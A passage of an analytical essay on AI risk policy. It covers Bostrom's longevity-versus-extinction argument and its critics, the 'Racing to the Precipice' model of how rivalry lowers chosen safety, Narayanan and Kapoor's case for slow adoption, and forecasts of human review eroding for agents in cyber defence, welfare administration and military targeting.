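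In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of extinction in return for living to 1,000, and he complains that the calculation leaves out future generations. He also thinks the caveats let Bostrom disown a conclusion that policymakers may well act on.

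Bostrom writes in his paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has also told critics that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as the correct view overall, but thinks it may be part of a better one. On consent, he answers that a patient makes the final decision about surgery and can still use an analysis of the odds. He expects concern for family to roughly cancel out, because old people who care about their grandchildren may want to wait, while young people who care about their grandparents may want to hurry.

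The reply about families doesn't cover people who are not yet born. The reply about consent is fair but incomplete, because a patient can refuse an operation while others go ahead, and nobody could opt out of the launch. Using averages is also a problem, because Bostrom allows *x* in a footnote to stand for the share of people who die. Under the model, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then be better than no launch, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. This is the lifeboat case on a larger scale, and it fails the requirement that risk fall fairly on those who bear it.

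A developer could also make this argument indefinitely, because people will keep dying of old age, much as a carmaker could always cite road deaths. Compared with the earlier cases, this one involves the strongest claim about harm from waiting, and a mistake would be the hardest to undo.

### How rivalry lowers chosen safety

Bostrom's model has one decision-maker, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

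A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives:

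*s* = μ / (*en*), or complete safety if this exceeds 1

More rivals or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
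| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, so the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks.

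That result fits Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead. It also implies that companies' release delays should get shorter as their rivals catch up, which outsiders could check. If a company with no lead paused for six months on its own, that would count against the model.

Cutting corners does not always help a team win, and the assumption that it does is the weakest part of the argument for a race to the bottom. Narayanan and Kapoor note that among driverless car companies, Waymo was both the safest and the most successful, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit fell behind partly because of their safety failures. They contrast this with social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and researchers still dispute how much harm those algorithms do. A race to the bottom is therefore more likely when an agent's harm is hard to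 trace to its maker.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, however fast the models improve. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still use simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail.

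Learning from real use is also slow when errors can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades, because companies could put only as many cars on the road as was safe at each stage. People may also not want to be test subjects for a system that still has bugs, which would slow learning further, as Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

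Part of this brake is weakening. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that evidence was mounting that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They still distinguish being able to do a task from doing it dependably. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they co-wrote a paper urging developers to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants many of their points about reliability and slow adoption, but objects that Kapoor and Narayanan use these points to play down AI's impact.

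The earlier cases suggest a different objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption. They cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices as an example of what slows adoption, but the FDA can relax its rules in an emergency, as it did for antibody tests. Patients without a doctor may also be less reluctant to try unproven systems. The forecast should therefore be most reliable where nobody can plausibly claim that an emergency or shortage justifies lower standards. It also excludes military AI, one of the areas where such claims are most common.

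Any forecast of this sort deserves caution. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for 2026 as eerily accurate about the technology but much less accurate about its social effects.

### Agents defending computer networks

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it, while a hospital must first go through slow organisational change. They warn that AI could temporarily upset the balance between attack and defence, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restricting the best models would delay attackers only briefly. They would rather spend on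 finding and fixing flaws in weakly defended systems.

Defenders lack time during an attack, and waiting for a person's approval takes up time as well as staff. If the forecast is right, companies will soon let agents disconnect computers and change passwords without asking, and will test new versions for less time before installing them. The accuracy promised in their contracts will stay the same. Large companies with good security teams will also get these agents before small hospitals do, although the hospitals arguably need them more. The forecast will have been wrong if most operators still have a person approve each disconnection at the end of 2028, even during attacks.

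Correlated failure is the main danger. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Operators would probably restrict an agent within days of such an obvious failure, but they might take months to notice a failure that quietly let intruders in.

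### Agents filling gaps in public services

A welfare office with a six-month backlog is short of staff, like a Japanese care home or a Utah county without doctors, so it would probably cut human review first. Officials would check all of an AI agent's decisions at first and later only a sample, without changing the official accuracy target. The agent would also handle claims from people whom a caseworker could have seen, and officials would renew each trial period when it ended.

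Some of this should show up in published figures. Utah will fit the pattern if most drug groups reach the final stage of spot checks while the state still has no good measure of whether patients without a doctor have benefited. Japan will fit it too if its health ministry lowers the required staffing further without asking homes to count falls. A rule would count against the forecast if it limited an agent to people with no other way to get the service and ended when the backlog cleared.

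Visible errors may not be enough to restore a relaxed safety standard. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. People complained publicly within months, but it took a court case to stop the scheme. The government kept using the method until November 2019, when it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. The calculation was far simpler than an AI agent, and the government adopted it to save money rather than to relieve a staff shortage. But the people harmed were poor and scattered, as many users of an AI welfare agent would be.

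### Agents in military command

An agent that plans operations or proposes targets doesn't fire anything itself, so an army can adopt it and still say that people make the decisions. The pressure comes from the enemy's speed, or from fear of it. The race model fits this case best, because enmity is high and few outsiders can punish carelessness. The model's formulas don't cover the worst situation, in which each side would prefer a disaster to the other's victory.

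Armies are likely to shorten testing first and keep the formal rule that a person approves each strike, but that person will have less time to decide. An officer who reviews 200 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each. With 1,200 proposals, the officer has 30 seconds for each under the same rule. Investigators could check this forecast against records of how many strikes each officer approved, how long each approval took and how often officers said no. If rejection rates stayed steady as the number of proposals grew, or if armies hired more officers to keep up, the forecast would look wrong.

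Zelenskyy's October warning that AI could soon lead decisions on the battlefield is a bolder forecast, because it implies that humans will lose authority over those decisions. The Pentagon's January strategy is also consistent with rapid change. But Ukraine's guided drones suggest that an army can let machines do much more and still officially describe a human as making the decision.

Safety standards relaxed for military uses are the least likely to be restored. A strike on the wrong target may come to light, but it is hard to tell whether a campaign failed because of a bad plan or bad luck, and much of the evidence will be secret. Bostrom points out that even a general pause in AI development could make the problem worse if it exempted national security, because work would move into military programmes with less transparency and perhaps less competent safety research.
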